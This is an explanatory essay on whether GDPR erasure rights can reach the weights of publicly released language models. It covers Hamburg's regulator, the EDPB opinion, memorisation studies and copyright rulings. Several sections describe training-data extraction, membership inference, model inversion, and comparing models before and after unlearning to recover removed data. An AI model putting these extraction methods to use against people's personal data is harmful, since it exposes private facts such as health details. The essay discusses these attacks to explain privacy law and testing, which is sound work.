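# Data protection erasure rights once model weights are publicly released

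## The right to erasure and model weights

The right to erasure lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data in certain circumstances. It comes from Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), a 2016 law that took effect in 2018. In a customer database, the organisation can find the person's row and delete it, but an AI model has no rows. It has weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Erasure is most difficult with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run, copy and change.

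Suppose that in 2015 a man writes about his cousin's epilepsy on a public forum and gives her full name and home town. Years later, a company copies the forum and much of the rest of the web, trains a language model on the text and publishes the weights. Many thousands of people download them. One of them uses the weights to build a chatbot, and when a colleague of the cousin types in her name, the chatbot gives her diagnosis. The cousin never published it and has never dealt with the company. She writes to ask the company to erase the information.

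### What training does with a forum post

Scraping is the automated copying of web pages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, divides it into four steps in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer chooses sources, extracts the pages, removes duplicates and stray code, and stores the rest in a usable structure. The forum post is still text in a file at this point, so anyone with access can search for the woman's name and delete the passage.

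Training turns the text into adjustments to the weights. A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Say the model reaches the point in the post just before "epilepsy" and gives that word a probability of 1%. The training software measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability, here about 4.6. At 50% the error would be about 0.7. For each weight *w* the software works out how the error *L* would change if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

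*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, the software averages the error over a batch of texts before each step, then moves on to the next batch until it has worked through the dataset.

Large models have billions of weights, and a single training step can shift nearly all of them. One forum post therefore leaves a faint change across the whole model, and later batches keep changing the same weights. No single weight represents the woman, and no index links her name to particular weights. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure across the organisations that build, distribute and run models, describes such information as implicitly encoded in the parameters.

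Training sometimes changes the weights enough that the model can reproduce a specific passage, which is called memorisation. Repetition in the training data makes this more likely, and the EDPB lists deduplication among the measures that limit it. The EDPB also concedes that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

The training files don't reliably show what a model has retained. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a model may retain nothing of a given passage. It may also output invented or inferred facts that no passage contained. The company therefore cannot settle the woman's request by searching its dataset, and someone has to test the model. Deleting the post from the files keeps it out of the next training run but leaves the existing weights unchanged.

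Her colleague used a system rather than the dataset or the model alone. A system is the model plus the software around it, in this case a chat page, standing instructions and perhaps a web search tool. If there is a search tool, the diagnosis may have come from the live forum page rather than the weights. The system may also include an output filter, which blocks or alters certain answers without changing the weights.

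### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (the data subject). Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Relevant factors include the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology.

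Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, data can count as anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero. The same information can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, so the assessment has to consider whoever is likely to receive it, which in some circumstances includes cybercriminals and rogue employees. For published weights, that could mean almost anyone. A licence term against extracting training data would do little to help the publisher, since the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a ban by law. The EDPB adds that identification typically becomes more likely as techniques improve, which is a problem for published weights because nobody can recall them. Regulators have disagreed on whether weights hold personal data in the first place.

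The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. According to the EDPB, a developer that hires a contractor to scrape data on its instructions will generally be the controller of the scraping. If the developer instead uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped, the scraper is responsible for the collection and the developer for the training. By the same reasoning, a firm that downloads the weights and builds a customer-service bot would be a controller of any personal data in its copy, because it sets its own purposes. A hobbyist who runs the model at home may have no duties under the GDPR, because Article 2(2)(c) excludes purely personal or household activity.

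The woman needs a ground for erasure, and Article 17(1) has six:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its purposes;
- the data subject withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground;
- the data subject objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (an objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing);
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
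- EU or national law requires erasure;
- the controller collected the data in offering an online service to a child.

Consent will rarely help someone seeking erasure, since the EDPB thinks it is most probably unavailable as a basis for large-scale scraping. Private developers usually rely instead on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. The person's remaining options are to object to the processing or argue that it was unlawful. Health data strengthens the second argument, because Article 9 prohibits processing it unless a listed exception applies. When a scraper picks up such data incidentally, the EDPB accepts that the prohibition may bind the developer only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The developer should still delete the data from its datasets when someone makes a plausible request.

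It is less clear what would count as erasing the data from a model. The Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* notes that the GDPR does not define deletion, and that past decisions have recognised anonymising, purging and delisting as forms of it. The post treats output filtering as an imperfect substitute because the data stays in the model.

Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also does not apply to processing for archiving, research or statistics, to the extent that erasure would make the objectives of that processing impossible to achieve or seriously impair them. A developer might invoke the research or expression exception, but no exception covers processing just because it is expensive to undo.

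Two further provisions concern copies held by others. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made personal data public and must erase it has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the data subject wants them to erase links, copies and replications. The aim, according to Recital 66, is to strengthen the right to be forgotten online. The controller does not have to make anyone else delete anything. Article 19 requires a controller to communicate an erasure to each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, and to name those recipients if the data subject asks. Article 17(2) applies once the controller must erase the data, while Article 19 applies once it has done so. This difference may matter for models, because a company that never manages to change its weights has no completed erasure of them to report under Article 19.

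The company might also reply that it cannot identify her. Under Article 11, a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not gather extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify the data subject, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless she supplies information that allows identification. A prompt that reliably produces her diagnosis might be enough. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this rule could give controllers a loophole for refusing requests against models generally.

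Cost and effort come into some of these rules and not others:

| Provision | What it does | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 26 | Sets the test for whether a person is identifiable | Counts: cost and time of identification |
| Article 11 | Suspends most rights if the controller shows it cannot identify the person | No mention; the test is ability |
| Article 17(1) | Requires erasure "without undue delay" | No mention |
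| Article 17(2) | Requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers | Counts: available technology and cost of implementation |
| Article 17(3) | Exempts processing that is necessary for listed purposes | No mention |
| Article 19 | Requires notice to each recipient | Counts: no duty if notice is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

On this wording, a controller can cite cost as a reason not to inform others, but not as a reason not to erase its own copy. This difference hardly matters for a database, but erasing data from a model may mean retraining it from scratch. Graßhoff and colleagues found conflicting opinions on whether a data subject can demand that. Article 12(5) allows a controller to refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, but its example of excess is repetition, and a single request about a medical diagnosis is hard to fit within this exception.

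Parts of this may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. In October 2026 the member states agreed in the Council of the EU to keep the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A Council working paper would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text as a new Article 29a. The Council also wants to simplify the handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

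The Council's Article 88bis, on AI, could matter more to the woman. The campaign group noyb, which firmly opposes the change, reads it in *AI* (2026) as a presumption that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, although people would keep the right to object. If that reading is right, both of her better grounds would weaken, because the processing would more often be lawful and the company's interests would more often outweigh her objection. When the Council agreed its position, the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, so none of this was law.

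### Hosted models and published weights

If the company had kept the model on its own computers and offered access through a website or programming interface, it could respond in several ways. The EDPB expects a controller running such a system to monitor its outputs constantly and, when health data or other specially protected data appears, to act at once by strengthening the output filter or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, the controller should consider machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. The company could also retrain the model without the forum post or switch it off. Each change would apply to every user because they all use the same hosted copy.

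This controls what the model does, but it can fall well short of erasure. A filter leaves the diagnosis in the weights. Graßhoff and colleagues note that people have repeatedly found ways around such measures, and they see little role for filters in erasure beyond emergencies. Still, a filter on a hosted model might have stopped the colleague from getting an answer.

The company loses most of these options once it publishes the weights. It can close the download page, post a corrected version and write to the downloaders it knows about, but existing copies will keep working, even offline. The company cannot monitor what those copies produce. It can release a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

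A company that supplies weights to a few named customers knows whom to notify under Article 19 and can use the contract to make them switch to a corrected version. A company that releases weights publicly has no such list of recipients. Meta's open-weight Llama models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a model on that scale.

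Downloaders also make derivative models by fine-tuning the original (training it further on a smaller set of data), merging it with other models, or compressing it. These derivatives may keep whatever the original retained about the woman. Graßhoff and colleagues call them "models in the dark", because participants in the chain rarely know anyone more than one step away. Even if the original developer fully erased her data, she could still find her diagnosis in a product whose maker has never heard of her request. Releasing a new version of the original does not by itself correct the models built from the old one.

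A corrected release can help expose the data it was meant to remove. Someone who can query a model before and after unlearning can compare the answers, and Graßhoff and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed the removed data this way. A host can take the old version offline, but once the weights of both versions are public, anyone can keep them and make the comparison.

What the company can do for the woman therefore depends on three questions. Does the GDPR apply to the weights themselves, or only to the training files and the chatbot's answers? If it applies to the weights, can anyone remove her diagnosis from them? If so, would removing it also change the copies other people already have?

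## Hamburg: the argument that weights hold no personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI) concluded that the GDPR does not apply to the weights of a language model. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, is not legally binding. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report, which draws on people's data but contains only aggregate results.

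If Hamburg is right, the woman with epilepsy has no erasure claim against any copy of the weights, whether or not they have been publicly released.

### From words to numbers

The argument begins with tokens, which are often only parts of words. The authority's example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A typical tokeniser cuts the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and replaces each piece with a number. None of these pieces is specific to Mia Müller. The same "M" occurs in "LLM", and the "ogen" that ends "gelogen" also ends "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in "personal data").

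A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the positions of embeddings relative to each other reflect how the tokens occur together. After "Mü", the token "ller", which makes "Müller", is usually more likely than "he", which makes "Mühe" ("effort"). The authority regards this as a fact about German, not about anyone called Müller. In its view, training turns specific statements into general patterns, and the model generates each output afresh instead of looking it up.

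HmbBfDI bases the legal part of its argument on the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court has found personal data in IP addresses, exam answers, an official's memo on a residence application, vehicle identification numbers, and the character strings that record people's consent to advertising. According to HmbBfDI, each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The authority argues that tokens and embeddings lack this "targeted association" and so do not "relate to" anyone. It concludes that it need not apply the Recital 26 test, which asks what means someone might use to identify a person.

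The Hamburg argument rests on a narrow reading of the cases. In *Nowak*, the 2017 judgment on exam answers, the court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, so an exam answer can relate to a person without working as an identifier.

The argument also focuses on pieces too small to carry the disputed information. Whether "ller" follows "Mü" reveals nothing about Mia Müller, but whether "gelogen" ("lied") follows "Mia Müller hat" might. That second prediction depends on how the whole network combines tokens in context, and embeddings are only one part of the weights.

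### What Hamburg leaves to erase

The authority's first thesis is that storing a language model is not "processing" under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. The second is that data subjects' rights therefore cannot apply to the model itself, though they can apply to the inputs and outputs of the system around it. The third is that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a breach at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

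The woman could still ask the developer to delete the forum post from its training files and the firm behind the chatbot to erase its record of the answer about her, but she could not ask either of them to change the weights. Deleting a logged answer doesn't prevent another like it, so she would depend on the firm's filters. The authority advises firms to adopt the developer's safeguards and add their own filters against extraction, although it doubts that extracted records would count as personal data.

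The theses matter most for open weights. HmbBfDI considers storing a model on an organisation's server irrelevant under data protection law. By the same logic, a developer that posts weights online discloses no personal data, so Articles 17(2) and 19 do not require it to notify anyone about them. A firm that downloads the weights need not worry about whether the developer scraped health data unlawfully. The remaining duties fall on whoever runs a system that uses the weights.

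### The prompt as a key

The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal reached a different answer at almost the same time in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), a post on the blog of his law firm, VISCHER. He accepts that nobody who opens a file of weights will see personal data in it. But when he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for Donald Trump's birthday, it gave 14 June 1946, and it gave the same date when he varied the wording. The question did not contain the date, so the date must have come from the model. Rosenthal compares the prompt to the key to a vault, and to the software that turns the numbers in a JPEG file into a readable scan of someone's CV. On this view, the weights hold pseudonymised data, which identifies a person only when combined with something else.

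HmbBfDI had addressed a related comparison, between embeddings and encryption, in a footnote. Encryption pairs each plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so the right key restores the whole text, whereas no key restores a model's whole training set. Figures in VISCHER help explain why. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes but was trained on about 45 terabytes of data, roughly 128 times as much. However, an erasure request concerns one person's data, which a model may still contain even if most of its training set can't be recovered.

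The authority also has a fallback argument about effort. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case on IP addresses, the CJEU excluded means of identification that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The authority thinks extraction attacks could fail on both counts:

- they take expertise that ordinary users lack;
- confirming that an output came from the training data requires access to that data, which developers rarely publish in full;
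- getting around a developer's safeguards may be an offence under German criminal law.

Researchers had estimated the cost of one such attack at about $200. The authority replied that this figure covered only the 25 million queries and left out the expertise, the working time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

These obstacles shrink once the weights are public. A downloader pays no fee per query, has no account to lose and can leave out the developer's filters. Running a published model on one's own computer hardly seems like breaking into anything. Verification is also easier when the request concerns one person, because the woman knows her own diagnosis and can recognise it without needing nine terabytes of text. Rosenthal's own objection is that no attack is necessary if an ordinary question produces the data.

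His test would not necessarily help her. Under what he calls the relative approach, the same model can contain personal data for one user and none for another, depending on whether the people using it are reasonably likely to enter a prompt that retrieves data about someone they can identify. For a firm that uses a model only to summarise its own documents, the model would usually contain no personal data. The provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about public figures, but it could argue that it need not expect questions about anyone else until such prompts appear. The woman would be in a better position than a private person whose name nobody has tried, because her colleague has already entered such a prompt.

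The relative approach is less favorable to developers that publish weights. According to VISCHER, a party that passes on information discloses personal data if the recipients can identify the people in it, even if the party itself cannot. Anyone can download published weights, including the woman's colleagues and relatives.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) go further in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, arguing that if someone can extract personal data from a model by reasonably likely means, the model itself is personal data. Every upload, download and round of fine-tuning would then need a legal basis. They respond to Hamburg and Denmark that the GDPR covers personal data in any format; that a model, unlike a statistical report, responds to a person's name; that data can be personal without being accurate; and that it is possible to find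 and edit individual facts in the weights.

Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, so that it gave the US president's surname as "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edited model answered the original prompt with "Macron" but still answered a reworded prompt with "Trump". The weights evidently held something specific enough to edit, and the edit did not fully remove it.

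In December 2024 the EDPB rejected a general exemption for models and chose a case-by-case test instead. The result depends on what a given model has retained. Both replies to Hamburg rely on evidence about one of the most written-about people alive, and the evidence on less famous people is more mixed.

### Personal facts in open-weight models

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, set out to measure what models hold about individuals, with erasure requests in mind. He sampled 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half had a large web presence and half a small one, judged by the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia pages. For each person he took five kinds of fact (occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship) and stated each fact in 11 differently worded sentences. He then compared the true sentences with versions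 that substituted one of 100 wrong values, such as "carpenter" for a biologist.

Raw probabilities would mislead here, since some occupations are common and some names suggest a nationality. Staufer therefore also tested scrambled versions of each name, such as "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe". His formula includes a baseline for an unnamed person as well, but this cancels out at the setting he used, which leaves:

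score(*v*) = average *L*(*v*, scrambled names) − *L*(*v*, real name)

Here *v* is a candidate value and *L* is the error from the training example, summed over the sentence. A high score means the real name makes the value more likely than similar names do.

Suppose a model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 2% after the woman's name and 1% after scrambled versions of it, and gives "asthma" 8% in both cases. Epilepsy scores about 0.7 and asthma scores 0, so epilepsy ranks first even though the model would produce "asthma" four times as often after her name. The test can therefore detect a link to a name even when that link would rarely appear in an answer, and its scores don't measure how often the model would disclose it.

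Staufer ran the test on 15 open-weight models. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of wordings for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. If a fact counts when at least one wording succeeds, the rate for the well-known group is above 80% for every kind of fact. Staufer suggests that this looser count may be the legally relevant one, because the GDPR's test depends on the means someone might reasonably use, and rephrasing a question takes no effort. Guessing would also succeed more often under this count, about 10% of the time with 11 independent tries against 100 wrong values, but that is still far below 80%.

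The results for the lesser-known group varied widely between models:

| Model | Parameters | Wordings with the true value first | People (of 100) with no fact found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 22.4% | 3 |
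| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 6.9% | 46 |

Rates rose with size among the smallest models and then levelled off, but when the larger models ranked the true value first, they did so by a wider margin. Mistral Small is the outlier, and Staufer suspects that its developer filtered or deduplicated the training data.

He also found that compressing the weights to four bits per number, a common way to run a model on a cheaper computer, barely changed the results. Only compression to one or two bits sharply reduced what he could detect. Many of the compressed copies in circulation would therefore retain much the same facts as the original.

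Even the "lesser-known" people in this study have Wikidata entries, and none of the five kinds of fact is medical. Staufer cites figures showing that 84% of delisting requests to Google come from private individuals, so his sample underrepresents the people most likely to want erasure.

### Whole books in Llama

Books allow a cleaner test of memorisation, because nobody would expect a model to guess a long passage word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked half the sample at random and chose the rest deliberately, including many popular titles.

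They gave each model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens of the book. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

The product shrinks quickly. Even if the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, *p* is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model almost never reaches that unless it has memorised the text.

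Two controls support this threshold. In the first, Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, showed no memorisation of the text unique to one Books3 title. It did reproduce well-known quotations in that book, such as lines from the King James Bible, which it had probably seen elsewhere. The second control tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes, no passage in one 2025 novel reached a probability of 10⁻¹³%.

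Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was the main exception. Passages that met the threshold covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of it. Starting from the book's first few words, the researchers got the model to generate nearly the entire text, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model.

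These findings undercut part of Hamburg's account. HmbBfDI described outputs as newly "created" rather than reproduced from something stored, and it associated the extraction of training data with fine-tuned models. Cooper and colleagues worked with models that continue text and had not been fine-tuned into chatbots, and they recovered a 304-page book, *Harry Potter*, though it was an extreme case. The authority's point about effort is better supported. Extracting a book in pieces would require already having half of it, and some passages might take 1,000 attempts with no sign of which one was right.

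Average memorisation rates are a poor guide to whether a model holds the data in a particular erasure request. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could accurately report that its model retains very little personal data even if the weights contain the woman's diagnosis.

### Repetition, size and training choices

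Repetition explains much of the variation. The seven largest models in the book study all memorised the same two areas of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing quotations that appear widely online. That would suggest a low risk of memorisation for a single forum post, unless other sites copied or quoted it. But Staufer points to earlier research that found models more likely to memorise rare sequences verbatim, especially those without context. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that a model retains nothing from text that appeared only once in its training data.

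Larger models generally memorise more. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models can memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data verbatim. Memorisation also depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 5.8% for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Newer Llama models tended to retain more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one piece of data, reduces memorisation more than deduplication does.

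How much text can be extracted also depends on the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with a short lead-in, and nearly 80% with a much longer one. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has retained nothing. Someone who remembers how the forum post began might retrieve more than a colleague who types in only a name.

### Recall or inference

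A correct answer is also weak evidence that the model has retained something, because a model can infer facts about a person from the prompt without having memorised anything about them. If the colleague mentions that the woman cannot drive and takes medication for seizures, "epilepsy" would be a sensible guess about anyone. Staufer cites research in which models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

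A single answer can mix recall with guesswork. VISCHER describes asking GPT-4o for the birthday of Max Schrems, the privacy activist who founded noyb. The year and month stayed the same, but the day changed with the randomness setting. Rosenthal concluded that the model had retained the month and was guessing the day. With the fuller name "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave the same day far more consistently. He takes an answer that stays the same under small changes as a sign that the fact is in the weights. The test isn't conclusive, because a strong stereotype can also produce a stable answer.

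Comparing a model's answers for different names helps to separate memorisation from inference. If the model gives the same diagnosis for many women with similar names and histories, it is probably inferring it. Staufer's scrambled names allow only a rough comparison. "Jane Eod" no longer looks like an English name, so the comparison may not remove everything that "Jane Doe" suggests about language or citizenship. Some of the facts he counts as memorised may therefore be good guesses.

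Whether the model recalled the woman's diagnosis or inferred it affects the remedy more than the harm. An answer that names her and gives her diagnosis is personal data either way, and Hamburg accepts that the GDPR covers outputs. Removing the forum post's trace from the weights could stop the answer if the model recalled the post. If the model inferred the diagnosis from what her colleague typed, the weights hold no trace to remove, so only a filter or a broader change to the model's behaviour would help.

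### Two copyright rulings

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, namely whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. Courts in Munich and London gave different answers a week apart in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and on 11 November the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in GEMA's favour. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated memorisation in the model as reproduction, separate from the reproduction that occurs when a chatbot outputs the lyrics. The court inferred memorisation by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the outputs. According to PwC's *LG München*, it ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. The law firm CMS notes that the court considered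 it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still render them recognisably.

The same court applied this reasoning again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original.

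In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights. Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, so its main copyright case then rested on the argument that the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the United Kingdom. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. It accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that a model that had never stored or reproduced the works was not one.

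The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the London one. The rulings do conflict, but the courts also had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model reproduced in response to simple prompts. Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, so the High Court did not have to decide what would follow if they did.

Both rulings have been appealed. Förster (2026) listed the OpenAI appeal as pending in April 2026, and Getty's was due before the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to memorisation incidental to training. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in another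 case, an adviser to the CJEU suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, but that concerns outputs, not weights.

The Munich court rejected an argument very close to Hamburg's, that a model holds only probabilities and not the text, although copyright rulings do not decide what counts as personal data. The court's method of proof would be harder to apply to the woman's request, because copyright protects expression, which in a song runs to many lines, while the GDPR protects people against the misuse of even brief facts about them. A model could produce the single word "epilepsy" by chance or inference.

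Hosted and open-weight models also differ in what a ruling against them could achieve. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and OpenAI controls its own servers. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a publicly released model is a copy of a book, each download could count as distributing another copy. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from the hosting site Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025. If weights can contain personal data, each of those downloads could likewise have disclosed it to a new recipient.

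## The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models

In September 2024, two months after Hamburg published its paper, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB to settle for all of Europe whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the GDPR's definition of personal data. National authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, rejects Hamburg's general answer. A model trained on personal data may be anonymous, in which case the GDPR does not apply to the model, but authorities have to decide this for each model, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

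The opinion guides national authorities, but courts can depart from it. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the EU's General Court held that such opinions have no binding legal effects, in a case Meta brought over a different EDPB opinion. Meta's appeal was still pending in June 2026.

### The two conditions

The EDPB first excludes models built to give out personal data, which it says cannot be anonymous. Its examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings to mimic someone's voice and a model designed to answer questions about particular people from its training data. The second example resembles a general chatbot that tells users about politicians, and it is unclear how to distinguish the two.

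For other models, the EDPB accepts that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. It also answers Hamburg's point about format: information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The test is whether someone can get the information out. A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely:

- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
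- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether they meant to or not.

The first condition covers deducing data from the weights with little or no prompting, including by methods that yield only probabilities. The second covers obtaining data by prompting the model, as the colleague did by typing in the woman's name. Recital 26's test of which means are reasonably likely to be used applies to both.

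The likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. Testing can hardly establish that on its own. Suppose the training data mentions ten million people. The developer picks 3,000 of them at random, attacks the model for each one and recovers nothing. If a share *q* of all the people were extractable, the chance of finding none of them in a sample of *n* would be:

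(1 − *q*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, which here is 0.1%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model exposes fewer than one person in a thousand. But one in a thousand would still be 10,000 people, and the woman might be one of them. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so each authority decides how much doubt of this kind to accept.

The opinion also keeps older criteria, under which data may count as anonymous if nobody can use it to single people out, link records about them or infer information about them. The EDPB thinks inference from models is realistic enough that models will very likely need a thorough evaluation. One example is membership inference, which means estimating whether a given record was in the training data. If a developer had trained a model only on posts from an epilepsy support forum, anyone who could establish that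 a post about the woman was in the training data would learn something about her health, even if the model never reproduced any of it.

### What public release changes

Developers can take measures during training and after deployment to keep a model from revealing personal data. The EDPB says an authority should still consider what someone could do with direct access to the model (paragraph 44). Measures that act on outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries but have no effect on direct extraction (paragraph 53). An output filter therefore does very little to show that a model with published weights is anonymous.

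The EDPB also expects authorities to reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use (paragraph 46). An unknown number of people can access the public model, using an unknown range of methods. Authorities may ask for different levels of testing and resistance to attack for each.

Direct access gives an attacker two advantages. The first is that they can make many more attempts. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing the diagnosis, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the model mentions epilepsy in one of every 10,000 answers about the woman. Someone who asks ten times on a website has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Someone who runs a script overnight on their own computer and collects 100,000 answers will almost certainly see it.

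That person would also see migraine, asthma and diabetes, and would not know which diagnosis was true. The second advantage helps with this, because a downloader can read the model's probabilities and run a comparison like Staufer's on her name and each diagnosis. Providers of hosted models can hide these probabilities, but a publisher of weights cannot.

### The evidence a developer must keep

The EDPB warns that claiming a model is anonymous is not enough to take it outside the GDPR. An authority should look at how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out before training, and whether it used training methods that limit how closely the model fits individual examples. The opinion calls differential privacy a crucial point to check. This method limits the influence of every unit of data, so it covers "any data subject", which a test on a sample cannot do.

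The authority should then look at the developer's tests. The EDPB lists attacks that a developer could try on its own model, including membership inference, regurgitation (getting the model to repeat training data) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model). Passing shows only that the model resists the attacks tested, so even thorough testing in 2024 doesn't establish that the model would resist an attack published in 2027.

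Ideally, the developer's file would contain:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and the advice of the data protection officer;
- the measures taken for each source of training data, with web addresses, including those taken by outside suppliers of datasets;
- the assumptions about who might attack the model and how;
- the ratio of training data to parameters, with an analysis of its effect on the model;
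- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how far, with the results;
- what the developer told deployers and data subjects about the remaining risks.

The test considers the ratio of model parameters to training data because a model with few parameters relative to its data has less capacity to memorise that data, although storing a single diagnosis takes almost no capacity.

If an authority cannot confirm from this file that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability under Article 5(2). The woman could complain without first proving what the weights contain, and the authority could ask to see the developer's evidence. A firm that downloads the weights never saw the training data, so it cannot produce such a file unless the publisher releases one with the model.

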